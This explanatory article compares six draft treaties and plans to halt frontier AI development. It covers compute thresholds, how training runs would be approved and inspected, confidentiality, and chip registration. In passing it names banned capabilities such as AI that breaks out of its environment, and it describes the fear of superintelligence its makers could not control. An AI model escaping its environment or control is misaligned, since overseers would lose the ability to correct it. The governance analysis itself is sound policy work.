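# Monitoring provisions in draft treaties to halt frontier AI development

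## Which draft treaties would halt frontier AI development, and what does each forbid?

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train these models in large data centres. Since 2023, several research and campaign groups have argued that governments should halt this work by international agreement, and some have drafted such an agreement or a detailed plan for one. They worry most about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI so much better than people at intellectual work that its makers could not control it. No state has signed any of these drafts, and the drafters mostly offer them as templates for negotiations that have not begun.

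Six drafts are detailed enough to compare. Three are written as treaty articles: a 2023 draft that caps computing power, and two 2025 drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit. Two are policy plans. The sixth, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, comes from a research paper and would let development continue until official testers judge the risk unacceptable.

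### Why a halt needs monitoring

A state that stops frontier AI development while its rivals continue gives up its lead and is no safer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced a pause elsewhere, it might take a couple of years for others to catch up. These rough guesses cover only the time until somebody else reaches today's frontier, since nobody knows how far beyond it superintelligence lies.

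Promises would not be enough, because Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher compared the problem with the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to retire nuclear weapons and each wanted to check that the other had done so. With AI, a country might want to check that another government had decommissioned a data centre as promised.

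Nuclear arms control has survived some failures, however. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, credits the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in its notes with keeping the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the weapons anyway. MIRI thinks a ban on superintelligence could not tolerate even one such failure, because it considers a single superintelligence comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so monitoring would have to catch the first violation. Someone who thinks the danger is lower could accept looser checks, so the case for the most demanding inspections depends heavily on this premise. Scher and colleagues also list drawbacks of the inspections, including leaks of sensitive information and some openings for authoritarian abuse.

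### What the drafts count

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters little by little until the model performs well. Post-training adjusts them further, for example to prepare the model for a particular kind of work. Inference means running the finished model without changing it.

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which the drafts measure by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding two numbers, and 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros. AI chips are specialised processors that do this work, running far more calculations at once than an ordinary processor. MIRI compares different makes of chip in H100-equivalents. One unit is the speed of a single NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip that performs 990 trillion operations a second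 in the 16-bit number format.

An inspector can estimate how long a forbidden run would take from the speed of the chips and the total FLOP. MIRI estimates that sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. At the same pace, they would need about ten weeks for 10^23 FLOP and two years for 10^24. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at full speed. MIRI bases its monitoring on this arithmetic, because a secret run above the limit becomes impractically slow if nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside the inspectors' view.

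The drafts count operations because an inspector could hardly apply their definitions of superintelligence. MIRI's book draft defines it as any AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test for that safely, and a test after training would come too late. MIRI would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but it uses FLOP because no one can confidently predict, before training, what a new model will be able to do. A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about. MIRI's precedent for one is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

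Ordinary regulation already uses training compute for a more modest purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2024) discusses it as a way for the law to identify models that deserve a regulator's attention. The choice of threshold matters far more in a ban, because a harmless model above it would never be built, whereas under ordinary regulation the developer would lose only the time and money spent on an assessment.

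A fixed threshold also permits increasingly capable models over time, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this computation falls about threefold each year. On that trend, a model that takes 3×10^24 FLOP today would take 10^24 next year and less than 10^22 in a little over five years. To address this, the drafts include powers to lower the limits, and MIRI's also restricts the research that produces better methods.

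### Six drafts from 2023 to 2025

The oldest of the six draft treaties grew out of a policy paper, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which proposed a multinational consortium to put advanced AI under democratic oversight, a global cap on the computing power that goes into any one system, and safety evaluations that developers would have to pass. In November 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) turned the cap into a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence", which Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil. The treaty has fourteen articles, takes some of its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and is open to every state.

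Its signatories would prohibit all civilian and military AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, and regulate developers and users of systems above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. They would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computation they use. The halt has no fixed term. The signatories would still have to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which could lift the Moratorium Threshold once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy such systems safely.

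Miotti also leads ControlAI, a campaign group that published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase policy plan, in 2024. Phase 0 is meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. It would forbid AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, AI without known bounds, and AI general enough to reach a superhuman level across tasks. Phase 1 would add international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states and rogue development. Phase 2 would use the time gained to develop a science of intelligence and build AI that people can control.

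ControlAI has since turned these aims into proposals for national law. *The Direct Institutional Plan* would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, and require companies to show, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. ControlAI also wants a national regulator to license developers above certain compute thresholds and benchmarks of general intelligence. Rules like these require evidence of what a model can do, which a count of computing operations cannot provide.

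*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre dated 5 March 2025, argues against building AI that matches or exceeds people across the board, and for building other kinds of AI instead. It proposes global limits on the computation used to train a model and on the computation used to run one. An international agency would agree the limits with the signatory states, where they would have the force of law. The agency could lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms. The halt has no end date, but the agency could raise the limits if that seemed safe, for example if there were provable safety guarantees, which nobody can yet give for a frontier model.

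The Conditional AI Safety Treaty dates from the same month. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals, made since 2023, comparing features such as their risk thresholds and plans for auditing and verification. It then sets out this treaty, which the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, advocates. The treaty requires supervision of AI development above a compute threshold and halts that development only if AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, find the risk unacceptable.

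This condition makes the treaty easier to sign and changes what monitors have to establish. Under a fixed cap, they need to know how much computation a developer used. Here they also need a timely judgement about danger, in a form that governments will accept even when a pause would cost their companies a great deal. Scher and colleagues at MIRI reject this kind of waiting. They argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well. However, a cap set in advance also stops models that would have proved harmless.

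MIRI's book draft of September 2025 is titled "Treaty on the Prevention of Artificial Superintelligence". MIRI calls it a starting point, concedes that its staff are not policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes, and describes many of the numbers as guesses in the annotations. Any state could join. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, and a new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Developers need no permission for training below 10^22 FLOP. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training, so the 10^23 limit applies. The treaty presumes that a developer who exceeds the limits without authorisation intends to build superintelligence, so a harmless purpose is no defence. The ban would last as long as necessary, and states outside the treaty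 would have no right to own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

Two months later, four MIRI researchers published the revised text, the November agreement. Scher and colleagues keep the limit of 10^24 FLOP, which they call the Strict Threshold, and the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP, which they call the Monitored Threshold. They replace the universal organisation with a coalition led by the United States and China, reasoning that no halt can work without these two countries and that they could bring in or restrain nearly every other country. The notes to the book draft had already mentioned starting with the two powers as an alternative.

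The November agreement is also more specific about how the halt might end, although it leaves the details open. Possible conditions include years of demonstrated success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and an AI project under global monitoring. The researchers think this could take decades, and any monitoring body would have to stay effective for that long.

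MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement in fifteen articles. A conference version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026), followed on 15 July 2026. Its abstract still describes the plan as technically sufficient "if implemented today", the same wording as in November 2025, and still warns that advances in AI could weaken the plan. The claim now applies to a date eight months later, although the researchers expect delay to make monitoring harder.

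The newest proposals of 2026 are national bills. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced one on 8 September. According to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Sobel's bill would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to champion an international ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced American legislation with similar aims. A national law can bind the companies in one country, but it doesn't give other countries the right to inspect them, as the treaty drafts try to do.

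### Where the limits fall

| Draft | Forbids | Allows under supervision | Leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap treaty, Miotti | Developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using systems above 10^24 FLOP; human-level AI and superintelligence at any scale | Developing or using systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, under national rules | Systems below 10^21 FLOP, unless a state chooses to regulate them |
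| *A Narrow Path*, with the national proposals of ControlAI | Superintelligence for 20 years; precursors such as automated AI research | Frontier development under licence, above compute thresholds and capability benchmarks | Models below the licensing thresholds that lack forbidden capabilities |
| Keep the Future Human | Training or running AI above limits that the agency agrees with signatories | Training or running AI above a lower threshold, to international standards | Computation below the lower threshold |
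| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Further development once AI safety institutes find the risk unacceptable | Development above a compute threshold | Development below the threshold |
| Book draft, MIRI | Training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 FLOP; restricted research | Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP; use of chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Training below 10^22 FLOP |
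| November agreement, Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research that advances towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP; use of chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Training below 10^22 FLOP |

MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is below the training compute of many existing models. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24. MIRI counts between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. It set the limit low as a buffer against better algorithms, and it cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap ships they already had.

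The drafts with this ceiling treat those existing models differently. MIRI would let people keep using them and restrict only further training. Under its book draft, a developer could put up to 10^23 FLOP of new training into DeepSeek-V3, about a thirtieth of what the model originally took. The 2023 treaty also forbids possession and use, so all 50 to 100 models would have to be deleted. Monitors could not verify the deletion by watching large data centres, because many developers have released their models for anyone to download, and a copy fits on ordinary disks. MIRI considers it infeasible to stop people from using models that have been released this way.

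The 2023 treaty's supervised band also starts lower, at 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's starting point. By MIRI's count, sixteen H100s would reach that in less than a day. The treaty covers users as well as developers, so a firm that only runs a mid-sized model would have to show that it follows the safeguards. However, the firm would answer to its own government, while under MIRI's draft, details of a training run would go to an international body.

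Limits on running models (inference), which Aguirre wants and MIRI largely avoids, require more monitoring than limits on training. A training run ends, but inference goes on all day in every data centre that serves customers, so limiting it needs something like a permanent meter. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for concentrating on training, saying that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures".

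The same compute threshold can set different limits in different drafts, because the drafts count computation differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers now do much of their training in shorter number formats, and on a literal reading those operations would not count. MIRI avoids this problem by using either the 16-bit equivalent or the plain number of operations, whichever is higher. Aguirre's definition, in Keep the Future Human, is the broadest. It includes the computation used to prepare a model's training data and, where another AI produced that data, the computation behind that AI too, back to the point where a person made a significant change. If a company had a large model write textbooks to train a small one, Aguirre would count the large model's training toward the small model's total. MIRI's definition covers only the process that adjusts parameters, so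 it would appear to leave out the large model's training. The company could then be well over the limit under Aguirre's definition but below the same limit under MIRI's.

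## How would a permitted training run be reported, approved and watched?

Both of MIRI's texts would still allow training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if an international body could examine each run under the procedure in Article IV of each text. The other four drafts leave most of the examination to national regulators or auditors, who would look at the developer's safety practices, the model itself or only the amount of computation.

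### Approval by silence in the book draft

Under MIRI's book draft, a government must report a planned training run to the new international agency, the ISIA, before the run starts, whether the developer is a company, a hospital or the government itself. The report must include all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The government must also let the agency's staff look at all the training data under supervision, and the agency can ask for any other documents about the run.

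Developers often adjust a run while it is under way, so the agency would approve a set of small changes in advance, and the developer would report each one it made. A larger change would presumably need a new report, although the article has no rule for that case.

The agency then has 30 days to respond. If it does not, the run may go ahead. However, the agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, and the developer cannot start the run while it keeps doing so. A government may appeal against excessive delay to the agency's head or its Executive Council, but the article does not define "excessive".

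The article lets the agency deny a run if its staff cannot see enough of the data, which contradicts MIRI's notes describing the arrangement as "reporting but not approval". The agency can also grant some activities a "presumption of approval", which implies that ordinary runs need approval. It is less clear how far the power to refuse goes. Inadequate access to data is the only ground the article names, so perhaps the agency must let a run proceed once the government has disclosed everything. But the agency could equally claim that it may refuse for any reason.

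MIRI thinks nobody can predict before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the agency could not learn this from reading the code beforehand and would have to find out during the run. It may monitor the training, and the government must hand over checkpoints on request, including the final model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters. Testers can run one from partway through training to see what the unfinished model can do.

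If monitoring turns up "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause until it considers the run safe. The order can cover a whole class of runs, so one alarming result could stop every developer using the same method. MIRI does not define "worrisome" or limit the length of a pause, and it leaves the details of monitoring to an annex it has not written. A government that discovers a run above the legal limits must halt and report it, and the run can resume only if the agency approves.

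Under the draft, the agency's Executive Council could also vote by a two-thirds majority to exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempt developer could train above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight, or have a smaller run presumed approved.

### Two signatures in the November agreement

Scher and colleagues removed the doubt about approval in the November agreement, which requires written approval for every run above 10^22 FLOP from inspectors who represent the United States and China and are physically present at the training facility. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The agreement drops the 30-day rule and gives the inspectors no deadline, so a run can no longer go ahead because they haven't responded. The rule applies in every member state, so a Brazilian developer would need an American and a Chinese inspector to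 come to Brazil and sign.

The inspectors also check the training code against a whitelist of permitted AI techniques. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which takes the place of the ISIA, keeps this list, mainly to enforce the ban on research into better methods. Such research is easy to hide, but it is of little use until somebody trains a model with the results, and the new method is then in the training code. Scher and colleagues would treat an unlisted method as evidence of restricted research.

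The whitelist slows harmless innovation, because a developer must wait for the CTB to list a new method before using it in a supervised run. Such waits could be frequent, since the agreement's definition of AI development methods covers model design, the training algorithm and even how a developer selects and prepares data. If the whitelist is equally broad, even small departures from standard practice would need a listing.

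The November text has stricter rules on physical access than the book draft. Inspectors may not take data or electronic storage devices out of the facility, but they can review code and data there or through a CTB-approved secure channel. The wording on training data is unclear, because the report must now include "all training data" but the next sentence requires supervised access to it, which is the only thing the book draft requires. The intent is probably that the data can stay on site. The final model can leave the site, since the CTB can still request it along with the checkpoints.

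Scher and colleagues also reversed the rule on confidentiality. The ISIA would keep information about a declared run to itself unless it found a violation, and would then give all member states enough information to judge for themselves. The CTB would routinely share information about declared runs with the United States and China. This fits a coalition in which neither power wants to rely on the word of international staff. Other members fare worse, because the United States and China learn about their runs but the article doesn't give them the same information about American and Chinese ones.

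The CTB keeps the power to pause a run, but either the United States or China can veto its decisions, so Washington could overrule a pause on an American run. China's inspectors could then refuse to approve the next American run. The CTB can now exempt medical and other safe uses without a two-thirds vote, subject to the same veto.

### Audits, licences and computation reports

*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that concentrates on the model and the organisation that builds it. AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during its development. They would have grey-box or white-box access, so they could examine some or all of the model's inner workings, whereas an ordinary user can only enter questions and read the answers. The fullest access includes the parameters, the signals that pass through the model as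 it works, and the ability to train it further. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level. American nuclear regulators, for example, have set a goal of less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core suffers damage.

Separate audits would cover information security, which protects the model from theft, and governance, meaning the developer's procedures for managing risk and its staff's attitude to safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency already assesses nuclear facilities in this way, by visiting them, reading their documents and interviewing employees. Accredited private firms could do these audits. MIRI's Article IV has no equivalent, since it regulates the training run and includes little about how careful the developer is.

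The treaty depends on tests that are still immature. The UK's AI safety institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* discusses Luca Righetti's argument that a model that does poorly on a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may still be harmless. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests whose results would persuade anybody, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with the model's help.

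The treaty does not make clear whether a developer may continue if the institutes cannot decide whether its model poses an unacceptable risk. The institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose such a risk, but governments have to pause development only if the institutes determine that it does.

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would let each government choose the safeguards its developers must follow, such as security requirements, numerical risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and third-party audits. Each government would also have to prepare and test an emergency plan for stopping a run before or immediately after it crosses the upper limit. Developers would have to share evidence of dangerous capabilities through an international communication channel. Governments would commit only to negotiating a protocol on foreign access, which would let independent evaluators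 investigate within their borders.

*A Narrow Path* also relies on national licences. In its American brief for lawmakers, ControlAI proposes a training licence for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the general version of the brief requires applicants to present detailed plans for reducing risk. The British version describes two other licences. Cloud providers and data centres that run at more than 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Developers who build on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

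Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes the lightest reporting. Its eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, asks companies to report how much computation they use to train and operate any model above 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP per second. Companies would start with good-faith estimates every quarter and later attach a cryptographically certified figure to each of the model's outputs. Aguirre thinks oversight could be limited to telemetry (automatic readings from the chips), without access to the data or the model. A regulator could also license a fixed amount of training, after which the chips would stop until the regulator gave new permission.

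Aguirre deals with dangerous capabilities separately, through tiered licences. Developers of the weakest systems would only have to notify the regulator. Developers of the strongest would have to give numerical guarantees of safety and controllability before they began, and independent groups and agencies would audit their safety cases. Aguirre's assurance that nobody needs access to data or models therefore applies only to counting computation. An auditor judging whether a powerful model is controllable would presumably need to see much more.

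### One medical run under six drafts

Suppose a consortium of hospitals wants to train a model on scans and patient records, using 10^23 FLOP and 64 H100s. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed. At 50 percent utilisation, the 64 chips perform about 6.3×10^16 operations a second and finish in 18 days. The chips would cost roughly $2 million at the 2025 price MIRI gives, which a large hospital group could afford.

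| Draft | What the consortium hands over | Who examines it | Who can stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap treaty, Miotti | Proof that it follows national safeguards | A national regulator, perhaps with a private auditor | Its own government |
| *A Narrow Path*, with the licences of ControlAI | Its identity, if it rents the chips; no application for a training licence | The cloud provider, under its compute licence | The national regulator, if the model has a forbidden capability |
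| Keep the Future Human, Aguirre | No computation report; probably a notification | A national regulator | The regulator, or a judge if the run endangers the public |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Access to the model, and to security and governance records, if the run is above the threshold | An AI safety institute and accredited private auditors | Its own government, once an institute finds the risk unacceptable |
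| Book draft, MIRI | All code, a FLOP estimate, supervised access to data, and checkpoints on request | ISIA staff, with the government as go-between | The ISIA |
| November agreement, Scher and colleagues | The same, with whitelisted techniques only | American and Chinese inspectors on site, and the CTB | Either inspector before the start; the CTB afterwards |

Under the book draft, the agency has 30 days to review the run, so the review could take longer than the training, which needs only 18 days. A medical exemption would help, but somebody would have to obtain it beforehand. The consortium might also want to use a new technique for combining scans with written notes. The book draft has no whitelist to prevent this, but under the November agreement the inspectors could not approve the run until the CTB had listed the technique.

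The consortium's margin also depends on whether it trains a new model or adapts an existing one. A new model would use a tenth of the compute MIRI allows. If the consortium adapts a model that predates the treaty, the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP applies and leaves no margin. Repeating one day's work after a computer failure would then add more than 5 percent to the total and could make the run illegal, in which case the consortium's government would have to halt it. A careful planner would therefore aim for a somewhat smaller run.

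Other results in the table depend on how the drafters count operations. Read literally, Miotti's 32-bit definition would let an 8-bit run escape supervision. If a regulator instead converted the operations in proportion to their bit length, the run would come to 2.5×10^22 FLOP, 25 times the level at which supervision begins. ControlAI's compute licence has a similar problem, because its threshold of 10^17 operations a second lies between the 64 chips' top speeds of 6.3×10^16 in 16-bit format and 1.3×10^17 in 8-bit. A hospital that owned the chips might or might not need a licence. A commercial cloud provider would almost certainly need one anyway because of its other chips.

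The Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives no FLOP threshold because AI safety institutes would choose it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews earlier proposals whose thresholds for regulation range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, so the consortium could face full audits or none, depending on which was adopted. Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a hundred times larger than the run, but he also counts the computation used to generate training data with AI. If the hospitals used a large commercial model to write artificial patient records, the total could exceed his threshold.

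### Trade secrets and patient records

Companies could object that inspectors would see their most valuable secrets, and the hospitals in the example have a legal duty to protect patients' privacy. MIRI expected this objection and, in its notes on both texts, cites personal and health information, trade secrets, banking data and classified material as reasons for restricting what inspectors may do with training data.

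The book draft protects the data fairly well. Agency staff look at them under supervision, a log records their access, and there must be safeguards against copying and unauthorised disclosure. The hospitals might still want to remove names from their records beforehand, but MIRI has no rule for this. The training code has less protection, because it goes to the agency as part of the report and only the agency's general duties of security and confidentiality cover it. The same is true of the checkpoints and the finished model. Models can memorise pieces of their training data, so a copy of the hospitals' model might contain fragments of patient records. The ISIA would also collect code, and perhaps models, from supervised developers worldwide, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

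The November agreement's ban on removing data protects patient records well, because nobody can memorise millions of scans, but it gives less protection to ideas. An inspector who understands a clever training method can remember it after leaving, and two of the inspectors represent governments whose companies may compete with the developer. The whitelist reduces this danger somewhat, because the code may contain only methods that the CTB has already approved. But Scher and colleagues do not explain how a company could get a secret method onto the list without revealing it to competitors. They also do not define the "information about declared training runs" that the CTB passes to Washington and Beijing, so it could include code.

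Military developers would have the most to lose from inspection. Article IV applies to government runs as well as company runs, so Chinese inspectors would have to review the code and data of any supervised Pentagon run, and American inspectors would have to do the same for the Chinese army's runs. Supervision and access logs would do little to protect secrets that the other side must not see at all. Governments would probably demand an exemption for military work or keep their military runs below 10^22 FLOP, and a broad military exemption would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

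The Conditional AI Safety Treaty could keep the most sensitive examinations inside each country. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a recommendation that public auditors with security clearance do the tests that require deep access, while private firms handle routine ones. Institutes may be able to carry out the deep tests only on models from their own country, so they would have to accept one another's results. This protects companies from foreign inspectors, but it requires China to believe an American institute's verdict on an American company, and Scher and colleagues thought they could not assume that kind of trust. Miotti's treaty would require the same trust, because foreign evaluators would have no access until governments had agreed on a protocol.

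Aguirre's telemetry would reveal the least, but it could be enough to enforce a limit on computation, since a regulator can see that a model is too large without knowing what it is for. Aguirre also describes attested training, which produces cryptographic proof that a developer used particular code and data and a certain amount of computation. MIRI's inspectors could use this proof to confirm that the developer had run the code they approved. Someone would still have to read that code once, because measuring computation does not show whether a method is on the whitelist.

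## Which chips, buildings and factories would have to be registered?

Inspectors can examine only the training runs reported to them. A developer who wanted to break the rules would train in secret, but a large run would need many AI chips working together. Most of the drafts therefore require some record of who has the chips. MIRI's two texts have by far the most detailed rules, which cover a chip from the factory to its supervised destruction.

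### When chips count as a cluster

MIRI's register would list covered chip clusters, which are sets of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over any network. MIRI chose 25 gigabits a second because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. Any one of these conditions is enough, so 100 chips spread over ten flats and working together over home broadband would still have to be registered, although they would be much harder to find.

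MIRI's examples of clusters that would have to be registered include a single GB200 NVL72 (an NVIDIA server with 72 chips), three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, and every supercomputer. A pair of eight-chip H100 servers would fall into a small gap in the drafting, because together they have exactly 16 chips. A cluster must have more than 16 H100s, and the exemption for small sets covers only those with fewer than 16.

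No sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so MIRI counts any chip that an owner could set up for AI. To compare different makes, it multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers being processed. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 15,824. The limit for a cluster is 16 times that, or 253,184.

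Taken literally, this rule would cover some ordinary offices. MIRI's definition of AI chips includes neural processing units, the small AI processors in many recent laptops. A unit that performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a score of 320, so an office building with 800 laptops containing such units would exceed the limit. MIRI surely does not intend this, and it leaves a more precise definition to an annex.

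In the November agreement, Scher and colleagues added a limit on memory, so chips also form a cluster if they have more than 1,280 gigabytes in total, 16 times the 80 gigabytes of an H100. The purpose is to prevent several small sites, each below the limit on computing capacity, from training one model together. A site with enough memory to hold a complete copy of a large model can work longer before it has to exchange results with the others, so slow connections hinder it less.

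The memory limit is stricter for some newer chips. NVIDIA's H200 is as fast as the H100 at this arithmetic but has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten H200s would therefore count as a cluster under the November agreement, but the book draft would let an owner keep 16 without declaring them.

### Why the limit is 16

MIRI derived the figure of 16 H100s from its limits on training. With 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation, as in the hospital example, 16 H100s perform about 1.6×10^16 operations a second. At that rate, they take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24.

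The 16-chip limit helps enforce the ban more than it helps enforce supervision of smaller runs. The owner of 16 unregistered H100s could secretly complete a run of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, although the treaty requires supervision from 10^22 FLOP. MIRI accepts some risk because a lower limit would affect more people and be harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars, and very few individuals own that many, so the limit would hardly affect hobbyists. MIRI's book had suggested eight chips as a clearly safe number, and the international body could later reduce the limit to that.

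### The register

Each government would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every cluster in its territory, bring the chips into declared facilities and send a register to the international body. The register would have to list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The connections matter because chips are much more useful for training when fast links join them. Governments would then have to send an updated register at least every 90 days.

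States have exchanged similar lists before. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave one another inventories of their capital ships, and the START I treaty of 1991 included a classified exchange of site diagrams and coordinates for strategic arms. But ships and missile silos are much easier to count than chips, and private companies own most of the chips.

Both texts forbid dividing a cluster into sets of 15 to stay off the register, or moving small sets from site to site to avoid monitoring.

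A government would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, even within the country. The November agreement also requires the CTB to approve the transfer first. Article V of the book draft requires only that the agency have an opportunity to observe the transfer, but Article VI bans transfers that the agency has not authorised. Both texts presume approval when the chips stay among member states. In an emergency, such as a flood, the owner could move the chips at once, and the government would report the move as soon as practicable.

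The notice rule has no minimum size, which is probably an oversight. MIRI counts graphics processors as AI chips, so a shop would have to give two weeks' notice before selling a single gaming card. In its notes, MIRI asks governments only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. It decided against registering every loose chip because it expects few powerful ones to be unaccounted for once governments have listed the clusters. A final treaty would need a similar minimum for the notice rule.

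Both texts treat broken, surplus and retired chips as working ones, so they stay registered until the international body certifies their destruction. The destruction must follow an approved method under supervision. Without this rule, an owner could declare a thousand chips faulty and repair them somewhere else. Nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission. Chips fail regularly in large data centres, so inspectors would have to issue certificates often. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price to make sure that nobody repairs them.

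### Which chips would have to move

Owners would keep their chips under both texts, and the largest data centres could stay where they are. In the November plan, a site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can become a monitored facility if its owner installs the necessary security and monitoring equipment. If that is impossible, the chips must go elsewhere. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents must move into a manageable number of shared facilities, and their owners would use the chips remotely. The plan has no general rule for sites between 1,000 and 10,000, so whether they must move would presumably depend on how easily inspectors could monitor each one.

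The hospital consortium in the earlier example, with its 64 H100s, would therefore have to move its chips to a shared facility and send its patient records there too, at least over a network. MIRI does not consider remote use very burdensome, because customers of cloud companies already work that way. This is true for many firms, but some owners bought their own chips precisely to keep confidential data in the building, and they would lose that advantage.

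Governments could reduce chip owners' losses by buying the chips or by offering subsidised electricity at the shared facilities. The US government could also take chips by eminent domain, since the Fifth Amendment lets it seize private property for public purposes if it pays fair compensation.

Inspectors must have access to the declared facilities, and MIRI suggests that they should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a country has too many sites to monitor, the international body can demand further consolidation. Governments should also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, to make it easier to check what the AI chips are doing. MIRI concedes that this is not strictly necessary and might cause more trouble than it saves, because many data centres now mix the two.

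Gathering chips in a few known places also makes them easier to attack. The notes to the book draft mention Iran, which agreed in the 2015 nuclear deal to keep its working centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow. Israel and the United States struck both sites in June 2025. MIRI sees the vulnerability partly as an advantage, because other states could quickly disable the chips of a government that broke the treaty. But a government that distrusts its rivals might withhold some chips for the same reason. Scher and colleagues left the Iranian example out of the November agreement but kept the argument that consolidated chips are easier to disable.

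### From the factory to the data centre

Both of MIRI's texts extend monitoring to chip production, because a register of existing chips would soon be useless if factories kept supplying unknown buyers. Monitoring would begin with the two main parts of an AI chip: the logic chip, which does the calculations, and the high-bandwidth memory, which supplies it with data. Inspectors would follow these parts through testing, packaging (which joins them into one unit) and assembly into servers, then track the finished product through sale and transport until it was installed in a declared facility.

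MIRI thinks registration is feasible because few companies can make the parts. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants can run the process that most AI chips need. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. The November agreement adds the caveat that China is developing its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips.

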